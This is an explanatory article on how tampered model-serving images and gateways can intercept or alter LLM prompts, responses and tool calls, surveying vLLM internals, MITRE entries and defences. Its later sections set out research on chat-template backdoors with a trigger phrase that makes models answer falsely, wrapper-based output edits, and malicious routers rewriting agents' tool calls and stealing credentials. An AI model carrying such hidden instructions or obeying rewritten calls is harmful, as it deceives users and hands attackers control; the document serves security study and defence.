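# Tampering with model-serving container images to intercept prompts and outputs

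## What is a model-serving container, and why does its code have to be trusted?

A trained language model is a set of files containing numbers, called weights. To use the model, an organisation needs a program called a serving engine, which loads the weights onto a graphics processor (GPU), accepts requests over a network, converts each request into the form the model takes, runs the calculation and sends back text. Organisations that run models on their own machines usually download a ready-made serving engine as a container image rather than building one from source code. The code in that image handles every prompt and response in readable form, so anyone who can change it can copy or rewrite the traffic without altering the published weights.

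### Images, registries and clusters

A container image is a packaged file system that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Starting an image produces a container, a running copy that the operating system keeps apart from other programs on the same machine. Most of the appeal is that one image can start any number of identical containers. *vLLM inference*, from the chip maker AMD, recommends Docker, the best-known tool for building and running containers, to anyone who wants a consistent and portable setup.

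An image consists of layers, each a set of file changes on top of the one below. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes how the image for vLLM, the most popular serving engine, is built. A base stage provides CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. A build stage compiles vLLM into Python packages, and a runtime stage installs those packages and the other software they depend on. The last step adds the serving entrypoint, the command that every new container runs first. The finished image therefore contains files from vLLM's developers, NVIDIA, a Linux distribution and many outside Python projects, and the entrypoint starts all of this as one service.

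A registry is the server from which machines download images. An image's address in a registry usually ends in a tag, a short name that its owner can move to a different image. The start command in vLLM's *Using Docker* fetches vllm/vllm-openai:latest from the registry Docker Hub, where "latest" is the tag. Anyone with permission to write to that repository can point "latest" at a different image, which the next machine to download "latest" will get. They can do the same with a version tag such as "v0.29.0". A digest, by contrast, is a cryptographic hash of the image, so changing a single byte produces a new digest. A machine that requests an image by digest gets either that exact image or an error.

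In the same command, the weights and the code come from different places. The command connects the container to a folder on the host machine that holds models downloaded from Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of models, and passes the container a token for the user's Hugging Face account. The code comes from Docker Hub, so checking the hash of every weight file does not verify the program that will load them.

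In larger installations, a cluster starts containers automatically. A cluster is a group of machines under common control software, usually Kubernetes. It reads a configuration file that names the image, picks a machine with a free GPU, downloads the image and starts it. If the container crashes, the cluster starts another. Unless someone has set up a check, the cluster runs whatever the registry returns for that image name.

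### The release pipeline behind an image

Each image in a registry comes from a release pipeline, an automated process that turns source code into packages and images and publishes them. Luu counts 1,918 changes merged into vLLM in June 2026, about 64 a day, and a new release every two weeks. The release notes for *v0.29.0* list 277 contributors, 91 of them new to the project. For each release, a manager picks the healthiest recent state of the code and adds selected fixes. Every candidate must pass the full test suite, a speed benchmark and an accuracy evaluation. The project then builds 11 Docker images for different hardware and briefly tests the finished images.

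Luu describes a reliability problem that also bears on trust. Tests that passed on a Monday crashed on the Wednesday, and no change to vLLM explained it. The cause was a new version of FlashInfer, a library that vLLM depends on, which the build had picked up automatically. The developers responded by pinning every dependency, including indirect ones, to a fixed version. This was not an attack, but new code from outside had entered the build without any edit to vLLM's source, and the team noticed only because something broke. The three gates check whether the server works, how fast it runs and whether its answers are right, so a server that answered correctly but also copied each prompt somewhere else could pass all three.

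### Four serving engines and their state in late 2026

vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, which contributed it to the PyTorch Foundation, the body that now hosts the project. Engineers from many companies work on it, among them Inferact (Luu's employer), Red Hat, Meta, NVIDIA and AMD. It loads models of more than a thousand architectures and offers them through the same web interface that OpenAI uses for its own models, so existing applications can switch to it with little work. Luu puts its use at more than 2.5 million image downloads a month. Of the four engines covered here it is the one in which a tampered official image would reach the most machines.

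Text Generation Inference (TGI), from Hugging Face, does much the same job. Its official image is in GitHub's container registry, at the address Mistral AI's *Text Generation Inference* gives customers for running Mistral's models. Development has nearly stopped. Hugging Face's documentation, *Text Generation Inference*, says the project is in maintenance mode and accepts only minor bug fixes and light upkeep, and it recommends using vLLM or SGLang instead. *Migrate from Hugging Face TGI to vLLM or SGLang on GPU Cloud* (2026), from the GPU cloud company Spheron, dates maintenance mode to December 2025 and reports that Hugging Face made the source repository read-only on 21 March 2026. An independent installation guide, *TGI*, also describes the repository as archived. A read-only repository cannot accept bug fixes, so the documentation's notice is probably out of date. Old TGI images still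 run, but a flaw found in one may never be fixed.

TensorRT-LLM is NVIDIA's own engine for tuning language models for speed on NVIDIA hardware. It appears to be under active development. The 5 August 2026 entry in NVIDIA's release table for Dynamo, its system for spreading model serving over many machines, lists vLLM and what seems to be TensorRT-LLM 1.3.0rc19, a release candidate.

Triton, also from NVIDIA, is more general. According to its release notes, *Release 2.69.0 corresponding to NGC container 26.05*, it gives remote clients one network address for any model it manages, and it can run vLLM as a backend for language models. NVIDIA now calls it Dynamo-Triton, and NVIDIA's *Dynamo-Triton* directs developers to GitHub for the source and to NGC, the company's registry, for the images. Releases follow the calendar, and NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.07* documents the July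 2026 image. Paying customers can instead use a slower branch that gets monthly security patches for nine months. The October 2025 branch reached the end of its life in July 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server PB October 2025 (PB 25h2)*.

"The vLLM image" may also mean an image that the vLLM project did not build. NVIDIA packages its own version, documented in NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.01*. The security company Chainguard sells another, *vllm-openai*, which it describes as comparable to the official image but with several differences. Many organisations add their own layer to whichever image they choose and store the result in a private registry. Each of these builders is another party whose pipeline, accounts or staff an attacker could use to tamper with the image.

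### Serving engines and gateways

A gateway sits between applications and one or more model servers. It doesn't run a model itself, but forwards each request to the right server and returns the response, often tracking cost and access. LiteLLM, whose official images are the subject of a later section, is a common choice. Like model servers, gateways see complete prompts and responses, and one gateway may see the traffic of every model an organisation uses, including models it rents from outside companies. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a compromised gateway library puts malicious code in the path of every request.

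They also say this kind of software is hard to monitor because individuals and small teams without much security experience often run it, and because the projects number their versions irregularly or ship under a rolling "latest" tag. Tools that look for vulnerable software by comparing version numbers therefore raise false alarms or miss real problems.

### Why encryption does not settle the matter

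A request to a model server normally travels under TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. TLS stops anyone on the network between the user and the server from reading the request or changing it unnoticed. That protection ends where the connection ends, because a program there must decrypt the request to give the model the actual words. The program may be the serving engine or a proxy that passes the decrypted text to the engine. The engine's response is also readable text until that program encrypts it to send back to the user.

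Encrypted disks do not help either, since they protect stored files and the prompt is in memory. Methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, but none of the four engines ordinarily serves language models that way. For now, the user has to trust the code running on the server. An encrypted connection shows that the server has the right certificate, but a tampered container will have it too if the operator starts it without knowing about the tampering.

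### The attacker and the two aims

The attacker considered here controls code that runs in the serving container or in a gateway. This attacker can record prompts or responses by copying them unchanged, or alter a prompt before the model reads it or a response before the user gets it. Neither requires modifying the weights, training anything, or finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave. Recording leaves the conversation looking normal to both sides, so a defender has to look for the copy. An outside observer can at least test for alteration, because the altered text differs from what the model would have received or produced.

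*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers on language-model systems into seven types, two of which are relevant here. The supply-chain adversary tampers with model files, packages, plug-ins or tokenizers (the components that turn text into numbers for the model). The insider or operator has privileged access to prompts, logs and deployment settings. Someone who tampers with a serving image can get in as a supply-chain adversary and then see much of what an insider can. The survey pairs supply-chain adversaries with signed files and reproducible builds, and insiders with audit logs and separation of duties, so an organisation that has prepared only for dishonest employees may have no defence against a malicious package. The survey also stresses that leaks from weights, from logs and from the text given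 to the model need separate remedies.

### Names in the security catalogues

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the catalogues that security teams use to look up attack techniques. The closest entry in ATT&CK, its general catalogue, is MITRE ATT&CK's *Implant Internal Image* (2019), number T1525. It covers intruders who already have access to an organisation's environment and plant a malicious image in a registry there. ATT&CK files it under persistence, the means by which intruders keep their access, because a deployment tool set to use the latest image will keep starting the planted one. The entry recommends regular integrity checks on images, code signing, and tight limits on who may create or modify them. MITRE ATT&CK's companion page, *Detection Strategy for T1525* (2025), recommends checking logs for an image build followed by an upload to the internal registry, and for a new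 version uploaded by an unfamiliar user.

T1525 does not cover an image that was already bad when the victim downloaded it. For that the better reference is MITRE ATLAS (2020), the sister catalogue for attacks on AI systems, and its technique AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010). Two of the sub-techniques apply:

- AI Software (AML.T0010.001) covers tampering with packages common in AI systems, and names inference engines, another term for serving engines, as well as the packages they depend on.
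- Container Registry (AML.T0010.004) covers an attacker who uploads a manipulated image over an existing name or tag, so that people and automated pipelines download it.

ATLAS grades the first "Realized", meaning that attackers have used the technique in real attacks, and the second "Demonstrated", a weaker grade. The grades apply to broad classes of technique, so "Realized" is not evidence that anyone has intercepted prompts from inside a serving engine.

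The catalogues contain little about that use. The only AI-specific consequence listed in the ATLAS Container Registry entry is that the image might contain a manipulated model. A case study that Trend Micro, a security company, contributed to ATLAS likewise follows a supply-chain compromise through to a poisoned model. Trend Micro calls it the first in ATLAS to document a container-based attack on AI infrastructure. A separate ATLAS entry, Unsafe AI Artifacts, comes closer to describing altered prompts and outputs. It covers templates and processing code that change what the model reads or what the user receives, but these come bundled with the model, not the engine. The *Container Registry* page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, repeats the ATLAS definition and so far links no defences to it.

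### Who might do it

Criminals have the most obvious motive, because people paste passwords, customer records and source code into prompts, and the container often holds its own credentials, such as the Hugging Face token in vLLM's start command. A state might want to read what a ministry or defence contractor asks its model over months, or to slant the answers on a few subjects. Neither needs prior access to the target's network if the target will download the tampered image itself.

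An employee with permission to upload to the internal registry or edit the cluster's configuration can swap the image without breaking into anything. Restricting those permissions, as ATT&CK advises, is one of the easier precautions to take.

Tampering is harder to guard against when the host itself is dishonest. A company that sells access to an open model chooses which image to start and may build that image itself, so it doesn't need to break into a registry or hijack a tag. Its customers see only a network address and the text that comes back. An image signature, a cryptographic statement that a named party vouches for an image, protects an operator who wants to run the right code but does little for the customers of a dishonest one.

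## Where does serving code handle prompts and responses as readable text?

The server decrypts each request, converts the user's text into numbers for the model, converts the model's output back into text, and encrypts the response. According to Infomaniak, a Swiss hosting company, every vLLM generation request enters a web server, passes to a second process that schedules the work, and runs on the GPU before the result returns to the client. Tampered code could record the conversation at nearly every point on that path.

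### One prompt in four forms

Suppose an employee types "The door code is 4921." into a company chat tool that uses a model on the company's own servers. The engine handles the sentence in four forms.

| Stage | What the sentence looks like |
|---|---|
| Request from the chat tool | "The door code is 4921.", labelled as a message from the user |
| After the chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn, then "The door code is 4921.", a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
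| After the tokenizer | 7, 310, 4522, 98, 15, 640, 33, 2, 8, 9 |
| On the GPU | Ten rows of decimal numbers, one row for each token |

A chat template is a short script, usually supplied with the model, that joins the messages into one string and adds the markers the model learned in training. The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number in the list. The numbers in the example are invented, and a real model's list is much longer. Here 310 stands for "The", 4522 for "door", 98 for "code" and 15 for "is". The door code became two tokens, 640 for "49" and 33 for "21", and 2 is the full stop. The other three numbers are the markers.

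Someone who copied only the token numbers in the third row could still recover the prompt, because tokenizing involves no secret key. The tokenizer's list, which matches numbers to text, is a file that comes with the model, and anyone can download it for a public model. vLLM's *Security* also lists a web address on the server that turns token numbers back into text and works without an access key, even when the operator has set one.

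The first step on the GPU can also be reversed. The model replaces each token number with a fixed row of decimals from its weights, and each token has its own row, so anyone with the weights can match a row to its token. Later layers mix the rows together, which makes the words harder to recover. An attacker who controls the whole container has little reason to try, since the plain text is in memory a few steps earlier.

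### From the network to the tokenizer

Prompts first become readable in the serving code when a program decrypts the incoming traffic. The vLLM project advises operators to put a reverse proxy, such as nginx or Envoy, in front of the engine. The proxy is a separate program that accepts connections on the server's behalf and usually decrypts them. Operators can also give vLLM a certificate and a private key so that it decrypts the traffic itself. When the proxy decrypts traffic, both it and the engine handle the request as readable text, so the proxy's image needs as much protection as the engine's.

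In vLLM, a process called the API server receives each request. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, it handles the web connections, converts text into tokens, loads any images or audio and streams the response back. Before conversion, the request is structured text containing the messages, each labelled with who wrote it, and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. If the operator requires an access key, the request also carries it in a header. Code in this process could therefore record whole conversations and any access keys sent with them.

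The API server can also run middleware, which is code that every request passes through on the way in and every response on the way out. Companies use it for ordinary jobs such as checking who is calling or counting usage, which require the same access an interceptor would want.

The API server then applies the chat template, which produces a string containing the user's message, the operator's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), and descriptions of any tools the model may call. A copy made at this stage contains exactly the text the model is about to read. The template ordinarily only produces text, so a malicious template is more a way to alter prompts, which the next section covers, than to record them.

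After the tokenizer runs, the API server holds the prompt as both text and token IDs. It sends the token IDs to the next process.

### Through the scheduler and the GPU, and back

According to *Life of a Request in vLLM V1*, a source code walkthrough on a personal website, the API server packs the request in msgpack, a compact binary format, and sends it to the other process through the messaging library ZeroMQ. Msgpack does not encrypt data, so any code that can read these messages can unpack them.

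When a deployment spans several machines, some of the internal traffic also crosses a network. According to vLLM's documentation, all communication between its nodes is insecure by default. PyTorch, which carries part of this traffic, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections without authentication. The documentation recommends putting the nodes on an isolated network, because an intruder on a shared network could read the traffic without changing any container.

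The receiving process is the engine core. Its scheduler decides which requests the GPU works on at each step, so it holds the token numbers of many users' requests at once. It also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess tokens it has already read. vLLM can reuse these results when two prompts begin with the same words, but the time saved can reveal the match. In research that vLLM cites, an attacker who shared the server could tell from response times whether a guessed opening matched another user's prompt. With eight-token openings, the signal scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Operators can prevent this by attaching a secret value to each user's or customer's requests, so that only requests with the same value share results. Code inside the engine core would not need to measure response times, because it has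 the tokens.

The calculation runs in worker processes, one for each GPU. For every position in the response, the model produces a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The engine picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next position. The logits are stored in tensors (arrays of numbers) and mean little to a human reader, but the chosen token is a number that corresponds to a known piece of text. Operators can install logits processors, small pieces of code that adjust the scores before the engine picks a token. Like middleware, they have legitimate uses and sit directly in the path of the response.

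On a server with four GPUs, vLLM typically runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers. In its larger example, eight GPUs run four copies of the engine in 17 processes, including four API servers. Any API server can send work to any engine core. Tampered code in one API server would therefore have access only to the requests that server receives, but a tampered image normally puts the same code in every API server.

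As the model generates tokens, the API server converts them into text. Parsers may then separate the final answer from the reasoning that some models write first, and pick out any tool calls. The server has the full reasoning, even though the application may never show it to the user. The server sends the response in small pieces as the model produces them, and either vLLM or the proxy encrypts each piece before it goes to the user.

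### How other engines divide the work

Triton has a different layout, which *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes in an account by the cloud security company Wiz of flaws that NVIDIA patched in August 2025. Triton routes each request to a backend, a component that runs models from a particular framework. In the Python backend, C++ code takes the request from Triton, and a separate "stub" process loads and runs the model's Python code. The two exchange data through shared memory, a region of memory that both can open by name. Other backends use the Python backend internally, so a request may pass through it even when the operator has chosen a different one.

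Text in shared memory is no better hidden than text in either process. Wiz found that an error message could reveal the name of a shared memory region to a remote client, who could then read and write the region through Triton's normal interface. Wiz lists intercepted data and manipulated responses among the possible consequences. Triton 25.07 and later versions include the patch, but the model's Python code also handles requests. Operators often keep that code in a folder outside the image, where checking only the image would miss it.

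NVIDIA's *Dynamo Architecture Flow* describes a vLLM setup in which Dynamo, the company's multi-machine system, uses a separate front end to accept the request, apply the chat template and run the tokenizer. An organisation that inspected only its vLLM image would miss the program that handles the prompt as readable text. vLLM can also run without its own tokenizer, receiving and returning only token numbers. Its container would then contain no readable prompt, though anyone who knew which model was running could translate the numbers into text.

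TGI and TensorRT-LLM also take in text and return text, so some program in each deployment has to build the prompt, convert it to tokens and convert the output tokens back to text. Option names and process boundaries differ between engines, so an operator can't assume that vLLM's defaults apply to the others. If vLLM runs as a Triton backend, prompts pass through code from both projects, and the operator has two sets of settings to review.

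### Recording without changing any code

An attacker does not always need to modify the engine, because it may already have a feature that copies prompts. vLLM documents several server options that record conversation text or load extra code into the path of a request.

| vLLM setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Request logging | Writes request IDs and parameters to the log at level INFO, and also prompt text and token numbers at level DEBUG | Off |
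| Output logging | Writes the model's responses to the log | Off |
| Log configuration file | Controls logging for vLLM and its web server | None |
| Middleware | Loads named code that handles every web request and response | None |
| Trace endpoint | Sends traces, records of how each request was processed, to a chosen address | None |
| Tool and reasoning parser plugins | Load code that interprets the model's text output | None |
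| Logits processors | Load code that adjusts the scores before the engine picks a token | None |
| Remote code | Lets vLLM run Python code that comes with a downloaded model | Off |

Anyone who can edit the deployment's settings can record every prompt by switching on request logging and setting the log level to DEBUG. Output logging records responses in the same way, but according to a note in vLLM's source code, it works only if request logging is also on. Logged prompts have no length limit by default, so a long document pasted into a prompt is logged in full. These settings don't change the image, so its digest would still be correct.

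Clusters commonly collect whatever their containers print, including these logs, and store it in a central log system that developers and support staff search. People with no access to the GPU machines could then read the prompts. Traces reveal less in normal use, since their main purpose is to show where time is spent. But the server sends data to the trace endpoint all day, so defenders should know who owns that endpoint.

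Older versions of vLLM logged requests unless the operator disabled logging. A later version turned logging off by default. An old image still in service, or a start command copied from an old guide, may therefore not behave as the current documentation describes.

Finding prompts in a log does not prove tampering, because there are legitimate reasons to keep them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue for logging raw prompts, retrieved documents and tool outputs so that security teams can detect and investigate attacks. Their proposal makes sense for catching malicious prompts, but it also creates a second store of sensitive text and makes recording a normal part of the system. A defender who finds such a log therefore has to check who approved it and whether copies go anywhere else.

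### Plugins and files outside the engine

A vLLM plugin is a separate Python package that adds to the engine or changes it. vLLM's *Plugin System* explains that plugins register through entry points, a standard way for one installed Python package to offer functions to another. vLLM finds and runs these entry points when it starts. General plugins, the most common kind, can add new model types. Platform plugins add support for new hardware and can choose the code that runs each GPU worker.

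vLLM (2025) recommends general plugins to organisations that want to modify the engine without maintaining their own version of it. They suit this because every vLLM process loads them and they can override specific parts of the engine. The same property matters to someone inspecting an image. All of vLLM's own files could match the official release byte for byte while a different package in the same image replaced one of vLLM's functions at start-up. Verifying the vLLM package is therefore not enough, and the inspection has to cover every package in the image.

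By default, vLLM's loading code runs every general plugin it finds. It lists them only in DEBUG messages, so defenders should get the list from the installed packages rather than an ordinary start-up log. The environment variable VLLM_PLUGINS restricts loading to the plugins it names. If it is set to an empty value, no plugins load, which is sensible for a deployment that needs none. This setting would not stop malicious code placed in vLLM's own files.

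vLLM treats endpoint plugins, which add web addresses to the API server, more strictly and loads none unless VLLM_PLUGINS names them. The caution is justified. According to vLLM's *Endpoint Plugins*, a plugin can register an address that the server already uses, and the later registration wins. A plugin could take over the chat address in this way and receive the prompts sent to it. vLLM advises operators to treat these plugins as part of the server's trusted code, and to review the server's list of addresses after start-up if they need to be certain what is running.

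vLLM loads some files that come from neither the image nor the start command. Its cache directories hold compiled code and other files from earlier runs, which vLLM loads without any cryptographic check, and some of the file formats can execute arbitrary code. If a cluster mounts a shared folder as the container's cache, anyone who can write to that folder may be able to run code in the engine. The folder of downloaded models needs similar care, particularly when the operator has allowed models to include their own Python code.

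Defenders therefore need to check both the code and the configuration. They can check the code by comparing the running image's digest with the approved one. To check the configuration, they need all the start-up arguments, the environment variables and the contents of any settings file, since vLLM can read its options from a file named in the start command. They also need to check any folders mounted into the container from outside. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) observe in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that organisations often sign or hash containers but leave templates and configuration files weakly protected. Checking only the configuration is not enough either, because tampered code can copy prompts even when every logging option is off.

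### What else the same process can reach

The words a user types are often a small part of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe a typical application in eight stages, in which a program between the user and the model gathers material from document stores, memory and outside tools and combines it into the final prompt. A question such as "Can we end this contract early?" might reach the engine with the contract and emails that a search tool found. Applications also commonly resend earlier messages with each new one, because the model does not remember them by itself. One recorded request can therefore contain a whole conversation and documents the user never opened.

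Tool calls add more readable text to prompts and responses. When a model calls a tool to search a mailbox or query a database, the call is part of its response, and the result normally comes back in the next prompt. Code in the engine would have access to both, even without access to the mailbox or database itself. vLLM can also contact tool servers directly, but only if the operator sets this up. Its demonstration tools include a web browser and a program that runs Python code written by the model.

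How well a recorder could identify people depends on the application. If each employee has a personal access key, the key links every prompt to a person. Many applications instead sign users in themselves and send all requests under one shared key, so the engine receives the same key for every user. Prompts often identify people anyway, because users paste in emails with names and signatures.

The process also holds secrets that have nothing to do with any one conversation:

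- the access keys that clients use, if vLLM checks them itself;
- the private key of the server's certificate, if vLLM handles the encryption;
- tokens for downloading models, such as the Hugging Face token in the standard start command;
- any cloud or registry credentials that the operator has put in the container's environment variables.

On deployments that use Ray, a system for running programs across many machines, vLLM copies environment variables from the main process to the remote workers, except for a small set of worker-specific variables and any that the operator lists by name. This gives the workers the settings they need, but it can also give them storage keys and internal service tokens meant only for the main process. vLLM treats the whole Ray cluster as equally trusted, so an operator who wants to keep credentials away from the GPU workers has to exclude them.

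## What can altering prompts or responses achieve?

Code that handles prompts as readable text can change them as easily as it can copy them. Suppose a buyer gives a company's purchasing assistant three quotes and asks which supplier to use. Tampered serving code could interfere in four ways.

| Change | Example | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | A hidden instruction tells the model to favour supplier B | A reasoned case for B, written by the model |
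| Different model or settings | A smaller, cheaper model answers | A weaker answer under the expected model's name |
| Edited response | The model recommends A, and the code changes the name to B | A recommendation for B, with reasons that may not fit |
| Edited tool call | The model asks a payment program to pay A, and the code changes the account number | A normal confirmation, while the money goes elsewhere |

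The four depend on the model to different degrees. Text added to a prompt works only if the model follows it. An edited response works with any model, but the edit has to fit what the model wrote.

### Adding text to the prompt

The most thorough measurements of added text come from a study of chat templates, the scripts that assemble each prompt. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed the templates but not the weights in GGUF files, which combine a model's weights, tokenizer settings and template in one download. The modified templates behaved normally until the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, called the trigger. They then inserted a hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt. The change added fewer than ten lines to scripts that can run to hundreds.

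In the main test, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions. In the condition codes, the first digit shows whether the template was modified and the second whether the prompt contained the trigger. The last column gives the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B, running on vLLM, answered correctly.

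| Condition | Template | Trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C00 | Original | Absent | 0.956 |
| C01 | Original | Present | 0.952 |
| C10 | Modified | Absent | 0.948 |
| C11 | Modified | Present | 0.044 |

The phrase does no harm by itself (C01), and the modified template does almost none until someone uses the phrase (C10). With both in place (C11), the model went from about 19 right answers in 20 to fewer than 1 in 20. The wrong answers were easy to believe. Asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, the model normally said the priesthood, which is correct, but under C11 it said medicine.

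Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, from seven families: Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi and Aya Expanse. Average accuracy fell from 0.896 under C00 to 0.148 under C11, but accuracy under C11 varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.002, while Qwen3-4B scored 0.676. Within the Llama family, larger models followed the hidden instruction more reliably than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that models trained to follow instructions well are easier to misuse this way, but say they have not established the cause.

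All 18 models ran on the llama.cpp engine. Three of them also ran on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, with much the same result. On vLLM, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 0.908 to 0.084 and Mistral-7B from 0.850 to 0.028. The tests did not include TGI, TensorRT-LLM or Triton. Any engine that runs the same template should give the model the same prompt, so the results there would probably be similar.

In another test, a hidden instruction directed the models to include a link to an address chosen by the attacker. Averaged across the models, the link appeared in about 90% of responses when the instruction called for a visible link, 81% when it called for one in a hidden comment and 67% when it called for an encoded one. The link never appeared under the other three conditions.

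These results indicate what tampered serving code could achieve, because a modified engine could add the same sentence just before the tokenizer runs and the model would receive identical tokens. The study did not modify an engine, however. A template is data that arrives with the model, and vLLM processed the altered one as its developers intended, so the digest of the vLLM image would have been correct. Comparing a template with its publisher's original would expose the added lines, but not an engine that adds text after the template has run.

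Fogel and colleagues also uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, whose security scans raised no warning. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, said users were responsible for the models they download.

In commercial services, added text might show up on the bill. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers, services that resell access to other companies' models through a gateway. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official service reported 36 input tokens and three of the routers reported about 4,400. Either a long hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain the difference, and the test could not distinguish between them. At one of the three routers, Wu and colleagues confirmed from the account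 balance that customers paid for the extra tokens.

### Substituting a model or changing its settings

A dishonest host has the most to gain from changing the model, because it can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes model substitution and fabricated outputs among the abuses a customer should be able to check for. An intruder in someone else's container has less to gain, and would have to bring in another model's weights or send the prompts to another server.

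Serving code also controls how the engine picks each token, how long an answer may be and, on some models, how much reasoning comes before the answer. Changing any of these settings can make the right model perform badly.

Wu and colleagues looked for such differences by asking the routers questions that the advertised models usually get right and cheaper models often miss. In the first round, 7 of 10 low-price routers gave answers that differed measurably from the official service's for at least one model, compared with 2 of 10 routers that charged the official price or more. With so few services, none chosen at random, that gap could be chance (p = 0.07). Some individual results are harder to attribute to chance. One router selling Claude Opus 5 scored 41% on questions that the official service answered perfectly.

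Another router's version of GPT-6 Astra sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, but answered the same questions correctly on other attempts. This is consistent with the router sending some of its traffic to an older model, but doesn't prove it, because a changed prompt can have a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues removed an instruction about when to refuse in an early trial, Opus's correct answers rose from 6 to 20 out of 40. Worse answers may therefore come from a cheaper model, an added instruction or a changed setting.

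### Editing the response

An edit made after the model has finished does not depend on how the model behaves. Arif and colleagues studied this with wrappers, which are scripts that build a model's prompt and tidy its output. A wrapper usually reads its options from a separate settings file. The researchers changed the wrapper and settings file in 15 deployments, covering open and closed models and both text and images, without changing the weights, the users' prompts or the serving engine.

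The experiment compared four versions of each pair of files, a settings file and a wrapper. When both files were clean, the output was normal. A condition written openly in the settings file changed the output, as did a trigger written into the wrapper, but in both cases anyone who inspected the right file could find the cause. In the combined version, the wrapper changed the output only if it was unmodified and a marker inside it matched a value in the settings file. Neither file looked suspicious alone, so a reviewer has to examine the two together.

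The changes in this study were mild, such as a visible banner or a line of text before the answer. The attack was also limited to what a wrapper can do after the model has responded. The combined version needs a secret key that the running program gets from outside, for example through an environment variable. Someone with access to the deployment would have to supply that key, so this version is a poor fit for an attacker who has only published some files. Arif and colleagues propose a filter that verifies the wrapper and records its behaviour.

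As with the templates, the engine had not been tampered with, but the user still got altered text. Code inside the engine could make the same edit. It would be simple to swap a link, a name or an account number, but much harder to reverse the conclusion of a long argument, because the supporting reasons would have to change too. With streamed responses, the code would also have to hold text back until it had enough to edit, which would cause a noticeable delay for long passages.

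### Editing a tool call

To install software or move money, a model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, and a separate program called an agent carries it out. If someone changes the tool call before it reaches the agent, the agent acts on the changed version. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes coding agents as the most serious case, because their tools run commands and install packages on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. One altered package name could therefore put an attacker's program on that machine, though a person reading the same name in a chat window might have noticed the mistake.

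This has happened in real services. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026) describes their method in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The team ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, carried out every tool call that came back and watched the effects. They counted a router as malicious only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control. They also sent planted credentials through the routers and waited to see who used them.

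| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

The nine routers in the top row altered the traffic, while the stolen credentials resulted from recording it. One of the nine altered nothing for the first 50 requests, and another acted only in sessions that ran without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go. A short trial of either router would probably have found nothing wrong, so the true number could be higher than nine.

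Nine in 428 is about 2%, but that is not an estimate for gateways in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it left out the services that large companies use. Wu and colleagues tested 20 routers that had English interfaces and took ordinary card or PayPal payments. They found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 responses to requests for code and setup instructions, but their requests contained no secrets, long conversations or tools that actually ran. Four of the routers returned tool calls after the request had switched tools off. All 30 of these calls came in the first of two rounds of tests, 24 of them from one router. The official services returned none in either round. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the routers had added the calls or failed to pass on the restriction.

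The effect of an altered tool call depends on whether any safeguards protect the computer. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people's traffic soon began passing through them. This traffic included 440 coding-agent sessions, 401 of which ran tool calls without asking a person. They also built a malicious router and connected four agent programs to it, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents accepted the format of nearly all the altered calls. This does not measure how many attacks would succeed, because a permission prompt or an isolated environment could still have stopped the calls.

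None of the four agents checked whether a call matched what the model had written. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, no mechanism exists to check this. An agent can at least refuse commands that use unapproved websites or packages. In a laboratory test by Liu and colleagues, that rule blocked every ordinary attack and 1% of harmless commands. Attacks designed to evade it got through every time.

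The router operators in these studies ran their own gateways, so they didn't need to tamper with an image. Their conduct shows what someone who controls a gateway can do, and tampered images could give outsiders the same control over honest operators' gateways. Many of the free routers run New API, an open-source program for which *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million pulls, presumably downloads of its image.

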